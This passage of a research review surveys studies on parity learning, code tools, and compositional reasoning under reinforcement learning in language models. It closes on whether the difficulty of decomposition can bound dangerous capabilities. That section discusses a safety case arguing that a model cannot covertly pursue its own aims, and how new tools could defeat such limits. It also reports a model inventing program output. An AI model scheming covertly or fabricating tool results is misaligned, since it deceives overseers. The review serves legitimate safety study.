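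They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on 1,024 examples. With supervised training on the full solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never earned more than the 0.1 reward for format. With AdaBack, it learned the task in under 700 iterations. With R3, an older method that trains on a fixed mixture of partial solutions, it reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 iterations.

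Amani and colleagues suggest that revealing the earlier pairs shortens the search and also reduces the number of examples the model needs. With everything else fixed, the model finds that either value of the last free bit can earn a reward, but only if the second bit changes with it. It therefore learns that the free bit matters and has to find only two more relevant bits instead of three.

The same approach restores the signal in the original parity problem. If the model receives the correct running parity after 19 bits, it only has to decide whether to include the last bit. The right decision always gives the correct answer and the wrong one gives it half the time, so the task-advantage ratio is 2 instead of 1.0000019. Suppose the model trains until it makes this decision correctly 90% of the time, and the developers then hide one more step. The right decision about bit 19 now leads to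 the correct answer 95% of the time and the wrong one 50%, so the ratio is 1.9.

The gains were smaller on ordinary mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters on GSM8K and two variants. One variant uses numbers in base 7, which the models had rarely seen, and the other joins two problems into one to make the solutions longer.

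| Training | GSM8K, 1 billion | Base 7, 3 billion | Joined problems, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 7.9 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Full solutions, then reinforcement learning | 36.7 | 45.4 | 42.7 |
| AdaBack only | 39.2 | 43.9 | 49.2 |
| Full solutions, then AdaBack | 43.2 | 49.9 | 42.2 |

The fairest comparison is with the second row, because those models also learned from full solutions. AdaBack alone was 2.5 points better on GSM8K and 6.5 points better on joined problems, but slightly worse in base 7. Reinforcement learning without solutions scored zero on the joined problems, so the partial solutions helped the model get started. AdaBack did not help when a model could already solve nearly all the training problems, as with an instruction-tuned Llama model on MATH, a set of competition problems.

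Methods that use hints still require someone to have the solution. For parity, the hints reveal the secret subset, just as intermediate labels do. Using easy instances requires less knowledge, because developers only need problems with correct answers. They could collect labelled strings with a single 1 without knowing the subset, if they can choose which strings get labelled.

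## Experiments that separate planning a computation from carrying it out

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's search stays short only if γ, the chance that the model proposes a correct next step, does not shrink as problems get longer. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) measured γ in language models with and without the ability to run code. (OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data.) They found that γ stayed high when the models could run code but fell almost to the level of guessing when they could not.

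### Recovering a circuit one term at a time

The task is to reconstruct a Boolean circuit, here a formula that turns a row of bits into a single bit. Each row has 12 data bits and one switch for each term of the formula. Each term has its own trio of data bits and contributes 1 if its switch is on and all three bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The row's label is the XOR of all the contributions, so it is 1 if an odd number of terms contribute 1.

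The model receives the first g terms in full and 32 new labelled rows, and must identify the next term's trio. Koplow and colleagues call g the depth. In the new rows, the next term's switch is always on, all later switches are off, and the earlier ones are on or off at random. There are 220 ways to choose three positions out of 12, so a random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

Suppose g is 2 and the known trios of positions are (1, 4, 9) and (2, 4, 7). In one row, all three switches are on, and every data bit is 1 except bits 7 and 11. The first term contributes 1. The second contributes 0 because bit 7 is 0, so the known terms together give 1. If the label is 1, the third term contributed 0, and its trio must include position 7 or 11. If the label is 0, the third term contributed 1, and its trio includes neither. With the experiment's settings, 32 such rows leave only one possible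 trio more than 99% of the time.

The method is the same at every depth, but greater depth requires more calculation. At depth 127, about 64 known terms are on in each row, so a solver has to evaluate about 2,000 terms across the 32 rows, compared with about 4,000 at depth 255. One wrong evaluation reverses the conclusion for its row. A solver that evaluates each term correctly 99.9% of the time would get all of them right in about 13% of attempts at depth 127 and 2% at depth 255.

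### Why shortcuts fail

The test is informative only if a model can't skip this calculation. The known trios have no pattern to exploit, because the generator picks each one independently at random. Simple frequencies don't help much either. Every row has exactly ten ones among its 12 data bits, so any given trio is all ones in about 55% of rows, and the next term is 0 almost as often as it is 1.

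A model could also ignore the known terms and work only from the new rows, but the known terms scramble the labels. For a solver that doesn't know them, the chance that a row's label equals the next term's contribution differs from 50% by

1/2 × (1/11)^m,

where m is the number of earlier terms that are on in that row. With one such term, the difference is 4.5 percentage points, and with three it is 0.04. At depth 31, a typical row has about 15.

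This formula treats each row separately, but the same terms scramble all 32 rows, so a solver might learn something by comparing them. To check this, Koplow and colleagues simulated ideal solvers with different amounts of information on 2,000 circuits at each depth. From depth 31 onwards, only the solver that had all the known terms as well as the new rows could find the next term.

### Results with and without code

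Koplow and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with high reasoning effort. The table shows correct answers out of completed attempts.

| Depth | GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | GPT-5.6 Sol, with code | Claude Opus 4.8, text only | Claude Opus 4.8, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

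Four of Sol's 50 attempts with code at depth 255 ended in server errors. Counting these as failures gives 44/50, or 88%, still far above the 1% it reached in text.

Guessing would give about one correct answer in 220 attempts, so 3 out of 100 is slightly better than chance but of no practical use. The results at depth 15 show that both models could do shorter calculations of this kind in text. Koplow and colleagues did not test these models between depths 15 and 127, so it is unclear where the decline begins.

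They also tested four smaller Qwen3 models, with four billion and 30 billion weights, each size in an "instruct" version and a "thinking" version, which is trained to write a long chain of thought. They gave every model 500 problems at each of six depths from 0 to 31. The larger thinking model did well on shallow problems but fell close to chance by depth 31. When it could run Python, it was nearly perfect at greater depths, and the smaller thinking model also stayed accurate.

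The instruct versions also improved with Python, but their accuracy still declined with depth, so an interpreter does not make all models equally good. A model still has to write a correct program. At depth 127, the larger thinking model often needed to run its code only once, while the smaller one had to run and correct its code several times.

Koplow and colleagues also estimated how many of the known terms each model effectively used, by finding how many an ideal solver would need to reach the same accuracy. For each additional known term, the 30-billion-parameter models working in text effectively used only 0.71 to 0.85 of a term. With code, the figure was close to 1 for all four models. At depth 31, running code increased total tokens by at most about 35%, and it often reduced them for the larger models.

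### A working program that the model cannot run

Access to Python could help a model for reasons other than running code. Writing a program might lead the model to a better method, and the extra rounds give it more chances to revise its answer. Koplow and colleagues tested these explanations on the two thinking models. After a model had solved a problem at depth 31 with code, they kept the whole exchange in its context, including the working program and its output. They told the model it could no longer run code and gave it the new rows for depth 32. The model made one prediction and could revise it three times.

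Over 500 trials, the smaller model was right 0.2% of the time at first and 0% after its revisions. The larger one stayed at 0.4%, and chance is 0.45%. The models had a correct program and only needed to apply it to new rows, so they lacked a way to carry it out.

This is strong evidence for these two models, but both were already close to chance at depth 31 when working in text. Koplow and colleagues did not repeat the test with Sol or Opus. A stronger model might be able to follow the program by hand at depth 32, since Sol made no mistakes in text at depth 15.

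### What the prompt gives away

In these experiments, the prompt provides much of the structure that the model would otherwise have to identify. It lists the known terms as logical clauses, gives the number of variables in each term, names the switch of the next term, and marks where the data bits begin. The model still has to work out that it should cancel the known terms' contributions and then look for the trio. Once the structure is clear, this is routine programming, since a short loop can test all 220 trios against the 32 rows. By contrast, Singhal and colleagues' prompts did not mention parity, so their models had to recognise the rule from the data.

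The known terms in the prompt are also always correct. Koplow and colleagues scored single steps and did not ask a model to rebuild a whole circuit from its own answers. Even at 98% accuracy per step, mistakes would add up over 255 steps unless the model checked each proposed trio against the rows before continuing, which the experiment didn't measure.

The results therefore provide good evidence that code relieves a model of executing the computation, but little evidence about whether the model can find a decomposition without being told how the problem is structured.

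### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

A dispute in 2025 was about the same distinction. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all now outdated, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had no tools and had to list every move. They solved small puzzles, but their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. Near that point they also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

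In one experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of disks. Critics objected that the models had probably already learned the algorithm, so including it in the prompt added no information. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had found the same pattern in a puzzle about swapping checkers, which seems to be less familiar to models.

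On either view, the models did not fail for lack of a plan. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble with exact computation and with following logical steps. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. But the models did not make mistakes at a steady rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12.

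Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model would write out. A solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which would take about 330,000 tokens at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move. Lawsen instead asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a Lua program that prints the solution. The models succeeded with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens. The program can be short because the solution is recursive. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare rod, moves the largest disk to the target rod, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it.

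This result is preliminary. Lawsen gives no success rates or number of trials, and explains in a footnote that the budget was too small to run enough trials for solid statistics. The reply is a short comment, and Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen has also corrected an error in the token estimates and a wrong assumption about what the models write.

The corrected estimates weaken the argument about length. Under them, a full list of moves for 12 disks would fit within the 64,000-token limit, but most models failed before nine disks. Lawsen suggests that the models choose to stop early, and cites one that wrote it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. This may explain some failures, but not wrong moves near the start of a solution.

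Lawsen was clearly right about another of the puzzles, in which pairs of people cross a river under certain rules. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases in a revised version of their paper, but pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, later repeated both tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep its answers short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, always starting from the current position. In ten trials for each number of disks, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks up, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. But the test doesn't isolate execution either, because the model had to work out how to continue from each new position. Two copies of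 the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth without breaking a rule.

The river puzzle gave the opposite result. With a boat for four, Gemini reliably solved it for 100 pairs, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few solutions exist. The number of steps alone therefore poorly predicts where a model will fail. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not let the model run code, so their results don't test Lawsen's claim about programs.

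Even if that claim holds up, the models may have recalled the program. Shojaee and colleagues barred tools for this reason. They expected standard programs for all four puzzles to be in the training data, so writing one would not be evidence that a model understood the problem. The Lua result shows how a model can use a published decomposition and leave the execution to an interpreter, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the recursion by itself.

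*Planning with Transformers* (2026) separates planning from arithmetic more cleanly. A language model writes the planning instructions with symbols in place of numbers, and either a second model trained in arithmetic or an external tool does the calculations. Comparison with the original system, which did both, indicates that most of its failures came from arithmetic rather than the planning procedure. Here too, the model had learned the procedure from training examples.

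### Carrying out an agent's plan

In more realistic tasks, people rarely give the model a complete plan. Oota, Herrera and Cabot (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied agents that choose one of four types of plan and then carry it out. Such an agent can fail by departing from a good plan or by following a bad one. The baseline agent wrote a plan and then chose its actions one at a time. Replacing that second step with a separate procedure for each type of plan raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, but only from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems in real software.

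Better execution therefore helped in both cases, but far less on software tasks, possibly because finding the right change to a program is harder than carrying out the steps once they are clear. Oota and colleagues also found that the best type of plan depends on the task and the model, so an agent still has to choose a suitable one.

### Computation that moves into the weights

Training a model with a tool can teach it when and how to call the tool, and can also change what the model can do without it. Two studies examined this in vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

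Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, gave two such models a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. They trained the models with rewards for correct final answers and tested them at 21 points during training, with and without the tool. By their measure, over 70% of the change in performance also appeared without the tool.

Ma and colleagues also trained both models without any tool and reached almost the same accuracy. When tested without the tool, one model scored 64.4% after training without it and 63.6% after training with it. The other scored 67.8% and 68.1%. Most of the improvement would therefore have happened without the tool, so it isn't good evidence that the models had learned to do the tool's work themselves.

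The models did not become very good at using the tool either. Training mainly made the tool less harmful, for example by reducing the number of questions that a model could answer without the tool but got wrong after calling it. Training did little for the questions that a model still could not answer without the tool. Ma and colleagues inspected some of one model's persistent failures by hand. In 82 of 100 cases where the model had not called the tool, it should have called it. In 99 cases where it had called the tool, it cropped the wrong region 52 times, and 37 times it cropped the right region but still answered incorrectly.

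*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) found similar problems in six models. Some called a tool without using the evidence it returned, and others used the evidence but planned their calls badly. A minority of well-planned attempts accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. A model therefore has to learn to use a tool's answer after it enters the context.

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a tool's computation can move into the weights. The researchers trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning, once with tools for tasks such as reading text and charts, and once without. They then took questions that the starting model got wrong on its own but right with a tool's output, and looked for those that only the model trained with tools could answer once the tools were removed.

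Cui and colleagues mainly distinguish missing computation from missing information. The software shrinks large images before a model receives them. If a small label is still readable, the tool only helps the model read it, but if the label is lost, only a tool that works on the original image can supply it. Among questions whose details were still readable, the share that only the model trained with tools could answer rose to about 19% and then fell to 14%. Among questions whose details were lost, it stayed around 2%. When the researchers gave the model larger versions of the images, these questions became nearly as learnable as the others.

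The 14% may overstate the effect, because any two training runs produce models that succeed on somewhat different questions. The 2% is not a good measure of this chance variation, since neither model was given the evidence needed for those questions. Comparing two runs without tools would have been a better check.

Cui and colleagues then trained a model to replace its tools. They gradually stopped running the tools, made the model write what each one would have returned, and rewarded it for matching the real output. This is the opposite of masking the tool's output. The share rose to 42%, but only to 18% when they left out an early stage of training on the tools' outputs. This difference is harder to attribute to chance. The resulting model averaged 74.3 across their tests without tools, compared with 70.8 for the model trained without them.

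So a model with tools can learn more than how to call them, especially if its developers train it to do the tools' work. But neural networks can learn to read text and charts from examples. These studies give no reason to expect a model to learn a tool's work when the tool computes a function that gradient training cannot learn, as we assumed of the shop's f.

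## Whether trained models find decompositions they were not shown

The experiments on execution gave the models most of the plan. Leaving the plan out is a harder test, because the model must put the steps together itself. Much of this research is about whether reinforcement learning can produce solutions that the base model would never have written, since final-answer rewards can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time.

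### Many attempts from the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current training does not lead models to find decompositions they were not shown. They compared base models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They also tested models for programming and for questions about images. None of the models had tools.

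Like Lin and Xu, they measured pass@k. The trained models were better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

Training can have this effect if it favours some solutions at the expense of others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and the other in 0.01%. Its average score with one attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but its average score with 128 attempts falls from 72% to 51%.

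With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for problems the base model rarely solved. On GSM8K, it solved 25 problems in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was correct. The base model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems.

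Most of the test problems resemble problems with full solutions in textbooks and on websites, so the base models had probably seen suitable decompositions. The study is therefore good evidence that training on such problems mostly makes known solutions more reliable. It is a poor test of whether training can produce new solutions, because the base models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, which left little room for improvement.

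Training on worked examples did extend what a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model whether they had few or many attempts at each problem. Tools may also extend what a model can solve. In Lin and Xu's experiment, the model trained with Python still outperformed the text-only model at 256 attempts, although access to the tool accounts for some of that lead.

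### Composing known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that base models catch up mainly on problems where training doesn't require the model to learn anything new. To test this, they designed a task that can't be in any pretraining text. It has 25 functions that change a string, for example by reversing it or removing repeated letters, and each has a meaningless name such as func_16.

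The researchers first taught Llama 3.1 8B each function separately. The model had the function definitions while it wrote solutions. The researchers then trained it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed, so it had to learn what each function name meant. Next, they used reinforcement learning with final-answer rewards on problems that apply one function to the result of another. For example, if the first function removes adjacent repeats and the second reverses the string, "tiheass" becomes "tiheas" and then "saehit". The test problems used only functions that were absent from the reinforcement learning stage.

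A model that practised only single functions in the second stage got about 90% of those right but solved almost no problems with three functions. Practice on pairs raised accuracy on three functions from 5% to about 30%, and on four functions from 1% to 15%. The gains also depended on reinforcement learning. A model trained instead to imitate its own correct solutions to the same pairs solved 15% of new pairs and at most 2.6% of problems with three functions, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 64% and 27%.

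On easier problems, with one or two functions, the trained model's lead over the model it started from shrank as the number of attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder problems, with five functions, the lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024 attempts.

Yuan and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify answers to the three-function problems, separating planning errors from execution errors. Before reinforcement learning, over half of the answers ignored the combination and more than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, the model no longer ignored the combination, and most of its remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function, which an interpreter with access to the definitions would have prevented.

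However, the prompt contains the nested function call, which gives the functions to apply and their order, so the model did not have to find the decomposition. The model learned to follow such a plan for combinations it had never seen. This is a new ability, but it has more to do with executing a decomposition than with identifying one.

A transfer test on the Countdown puzzle comes closer to what a model with tools needs. The player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99, without being told the steps. A model that had learned the string functions and basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs of functions raised this to 35%, without further practice on Countdown. The resulting model solved only about 6% of puzzles with four numbers. There are at most 192 ways to combine three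 numbers and 7,680 ways to combine four, so a short program could try them all. Solutions to such puzzles are also probably common in pretraining text.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied reinforcement learning on Countdown. Their models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had seen in training and use arrangements of operations that were new to them. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b ÷ (c + d)). This may be because a model that writes from left to right has to commit to *a* before working out the rest.

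### When models get no practice on combinations

Results are worse when training covers only separate skills. In *OMEGA*, a 2025 set of mathematics problems, researchers trained models on two skills at a time but left out every problem that required both. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems for each skill but improved little on the combined problems. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero.

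Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training, and *Composition-RL* (2026) supports their explanation. It trained models on pairs of mathematics problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this training raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Here too, the prompt gives the order of the steps.

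Training on combined problems is not always enough. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to do arithmetic modulo 11, using arbitrary symbols for the numbers. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five small problems. The model improved substantially if its earlier worked examples had included chains of two, but not at all if they had included only separate problems, even though it could solve each part on its own.

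They describe this as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One difference is that the Llama model practised on pairs during reinforcement learning, while the Qwen model faced at least three parts from the start. A model that carries a result correctly from one part to the next 10% of the time, and makes no other mistakes, would solve 10% of pairs but only 0.01% of chains of five. With just eleven possible answers, a guess is right 9% of the time, so lucky guesses would far outnumber real solutions among the rewarded attempts at chains of five.

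Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found something similar in three small models on artificial tasks. Some versions could carry out every step reliably but failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest amount of training on worked examples that combined the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start improving them. Qu therefore suggests measuring how often a model writes a complete solution, and how well it performs each step in isolation, before starting reinforcement learning. Qu also cites work by Qin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning mainly made execution more reliable, while weak planning limited the models on newer kinds of problems.

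Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning could discover a missing method. Some of their problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. For example, if adding 3 and then multiplying by 5 gives 2 modulo 11, the starting number is 4. The easiest way to find it is to undo the operations in reverse order. Working forward requires carrying an unknown x through every step and then solving an equation.

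One version of the model received worked examples of the forward method, one of the backward method, and one of both. All three were then trained with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The table gives each version's accuracy on problems with six to nine operations, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Method in the worked examples | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
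| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model quickly learned which method suited each type of problem when both were available, but it never found the other method when it had only one. The scores that failed to improve were barely above the 9% expected from guessing, so the rewards contained little information about what to change. The Qwen model had almost certainly been exposed to the idea of undoing operations in pretraining, but repeated practice on the other method had probably made it very unlikely to try that approach.

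*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a more favourable result from an artificial grammar. The pretrained model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it could solve them within 16. Reinforcement learning first made the basic steps more reliable, and the model then began to combine several of them into larger steps. This worked only if pretraining had organised the basic facts into procedures.

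The pretrained model may have been able to solve these problems despite scoring zero. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will fail all 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time. Either way, sampling a base model even a thousand times can miss what it will be able to do after training.

All of these experiments used fairly small models, and most used artificial tasks. A stronger base model would produce more of the combinations from the start, so rewards could teach it more. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also treats longer chains, switching between skills, and using results from distant earlier steps as separate difficulties.

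### What rewards taught tool users and what needed examples

A model with tools can learn a good deal from rewards alone. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math base models a Python interpreter and trained them by reinforcement learning without worked examples. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1, and they masked the interpreter's output. On the 2024 AIME, the seven-billion-parameter model reached 43.3%, about 14 points (four problems) more than the same base model after reinforcement learning without a tool.

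In the first 100 training steps, the share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80%, and more of the code ran without errors. Li and colleagues also describe the model fixing a program after an error message, and using code to check an answer it had worked out in text. They attribute these habits to the rewards alone.

However, the model already wrote code in 40% of its answers at the start, probably in part because the prompt asked it to use programs. By default, it could make only one call per problem, so it had to learn what to compute but had no sequence of calls to discover. Allowing a second call raised the average accuracy of the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights, by about two points. The training problems came from published competition collections, so the base models may well have seen methods for solving many of them.

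Other models rarely use tools at first, so rewards have little tool use to strengthen. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to two Qwen3 models already trained to write long chains of thought. The model with four billion weights averaged 0.07 calls per attempt, and the one with 30 billion made practically none. Access to Python reduced the larger model's accuracy on a set of hard competition problems from 66% to 58%.

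One of their examples shows why calling Python late may not help. In a counting problem with symmetries, the larger model reasoned in text and arrived at 75.625, which can't be a count. It then wrote a program that used the same wrong assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, but the correct answer was 88. Python did the arithmetic correctly, but the model had set up the wrong calculation.

Cheng and colleagues therefore began with worked examples from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, which often called Python to run short pieces of code. They also tried a teacher that was about as accurate but wrote longer programs. A small model trained on that teacher's solutions was less accurate than one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's, and called Python only 1.2 times per problem, compared with 29.3.

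The choice of problems also made a difference. On the 2025 HMMT, another mathematics competition, examples from randomly chosen problems raised the smaller model's accuracy with Python from 58.3% to 69.6%. Examples from problems where Python had greatly helped the teacher raised it to 75.0%.

These examples also led the smaller model to write programs even when it had to work without Python, make up their output and continue from there. Its accuracy without tools on the hard competition problems fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Mixing text-only solutions into the examples raised it to 49.0%.

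The researchers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. For the larger model, this worked after eight passes through the worked examples but collapsed after one or 16. After one pass, the model called Python often but badly. After 16, it had apparently begun to copy incidental features of the teacher's solutions. The final models scored 96.7% and 99.2% on the 2025 AIME, and the larger one matched its teacher.

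So the habit of alternating between reasoning and short tool calls came from the worked examples, and rewards then made it more effective. The models still had to decide what to compute for each new problem, but there are many published solutions to similar competition problems.

### Choosing among undocumented tools

Public text is less useful if the model doesn't know what its tools do. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh et al., 2026) tested GPT-5 with tools whose documentation was missing or incomplete. It also tested a method in which the model tries the tools, then a second model (or another copy of the same one) rewrites the tool descriptions based on the results.

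Two of their tasks separate errors in calling a tool from errors in choosing one. In the first, the model must call a simple function, such as one that computes the area of a polygon. The function comes with a description and a meaningless name, but no information about its inputs. In the second, the model plays chess by picking a tool at each turn to suggest the move. Every chess tool takes the current position as its input, so the difficulty lies in choosing the right tool. One version has four tools that specialise in different phases of the game, and another has three tools of different playing strengths.

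The table gives GPT-5's results on these tasks and on a third, which requires finding obscure facts with nine specialised search engines. The chess figures show how often the model chose the best tool, and the other figures show how often it completed the task.

| Task | Before exploring | After exploring | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple functions, inputs undocumented | 0% | 86% | 95% |
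| Chess, four specialists | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess, three playing strengths | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Nine search engines | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |

GPT-5 failed at first with the simple functions because it kept calling them without inputs. This was easy to correct because a malformed call produces an error message that points to the problem. A badly chosen chess tool, however, still returns a legal move, and the effect of the choice may not show until much later in the game. Without documentation, GPT-5 chose among the four chess specialists about as well as by guessing. Exploration closed less than half of the gap between having no documentation and having full documentation.

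With the search engines, GPT-5 answered fewer than a quarter of the questions even when it had documentation of what each engine covered, so a lack of documentation was not the main obstacle. It still had to work out which searches would lead to the answer, and the engines may have missed relevant pages.

GPT-5 could not have learned from its training text which chess tool was which, because Hallinan and colleagues set up the tools themselves. The tools' strengths were therefore hidden parameters, like the secret subset in parity, and exploration revealed very little about them. The 29.1% score somewhat understates what GPT-5 learned, since it counts choosing a weaker tool as wrong even if that tool is good enough to beat the opponent, and GPT-5's overall playing strength did improve. When the strength of each tool was written down for it, GPT-5 chose correctly every time.

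## Whether the difficulty of decomposition can serve as a safety limit

A few sentences of documentation ended GPT-5's trouble choosing among the three chess tools. A safety argument can rely on the difficulty of a decomposition only if no fix this simple can remove that difficulty.

A hardness limit is a claim that a behaviour is absent because training could not have produced what the behaviour requires. The original argument about the shop's French replies placed the limit at computing f, and an interpreter got past it. A revised argument would place the limit at the decomposition. The behaviour requires a certain sequence of tool calls, training cannot have taught the model that sequence, and so the model lacks the behaviour. A limit of this kind is usable if it meets five conditions:

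1. Every route to the behaviour needs the hard decomposition.
2. The decomposition is hard in typical cases, and for the training that developers actually use.
3. No text, tool, prompt or other model supplies it.
4. The limit survives easier practice problems, better base models and search while the model is in use.
5. Someone can measure how far a given model is from the limit.

### A lock that never clicks

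The best candidate for a safety limit is a task that requires a plan nobody has published, where a nearly correct attempt does no better than a random one and there are no easier versions to practise on. Finding the plan is then like opening a combination lock that gives no sign of progress until every dial is right. If the plan consists of ten calls, each to one of fifty tools, there are 50^10 possible sequences. A reward for the final answer teaches a model practically nothing about such a task, because the reward either almost never arrives or, as with parity, arrives almost as often after wrong steps as after right ones.

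*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes a case where this failure was complete. The puzzle is a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long, and the model must write out the path from the centre to a given endpoint. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights never solved it before training, so ordinary reinforcement learning did not improve it. Three methods designed for scarce rewards also left its success rate at zero. Two of them grade each step by whether it raises the success rate of attempts that continue from there, but if none of those attempts succeeds, every step gets the same grade. All four methods worked on a version with three branches of three points, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

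*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that rewarding only success raised a model's accuracy on mazes from 66.1% to 72.9%, but gave little useful signal on two harder puzzles that the model almost never solved at first. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) mathematically analyses a learner that must hit a small target. It similarly shows that rare rewards can make learning exponentially slow without a curriculum (a planned progression of training problems).

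Models cannot learn some plans from rewards, at least under the conditions of these studies. The case for treating this difficulty as a safety limit depends on whether those conditions last.

### Other routes to the same result

A hardness limit applies to one decomposition, but the safety concern is the result, which several decompositions can often produce. If each of the ten steps has five acceptable tools instead of one, almost ten million tool sequences work, and a random attempt succeeds once in 10^10 tries instead of once in 10^17. To rule out the result, developers have to show that every decomposition leading to it is hard to find, including those nobody has thought of.

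Showing that a model lacks some capability, even conclusively, rules out only the harms that require that capability. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own aims, because this would take both exceptional stealth and some awareness of its own situation, and the model did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concludes that the first premise, that such harm would take both abilities, was not established. It cites two accidents that required no unusual ability from anyone involved. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a mistake in deploying trading software cost Knight Capital more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

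### Typical problems and real training

Planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, but the planner that Liu and colleagues combined with GPT-4 solved 90% of the block-stacking problems. A worst-case theorem would have been a poor guide to what that system could do. Parity is a better basis for a safety limit in this respect, because gradient training on random strings fails for almost every large subset of the bits.

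To serve as a safety limit, a theorem must also cover the training that developers actually use. For one stylised family of training sets, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training fails without easy problems, but they point out that the proof does not cover every possible curriculum. In their experiments, the Qwen model trained without easy problems still solved about half of the hardest ones.

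Language models also go through pretraining, worked examples and often several rounds of rewards. The theorems on parity and on chains each cover only one kind of training, and none of them rules out that a model trained in all these ways could learn to decompose a problem.

### One new tool

Tools can remove the limit even if the model stays exactly the same. Take the plan of ten calls to fifty tools, which has about 10^17 possible sequences. Suppose someone adds a composite tool that carries out the last nine calls. The plan now takes two calls, one to an old tool and one to the new one. With 51 tools there are

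51^2 = 2,601

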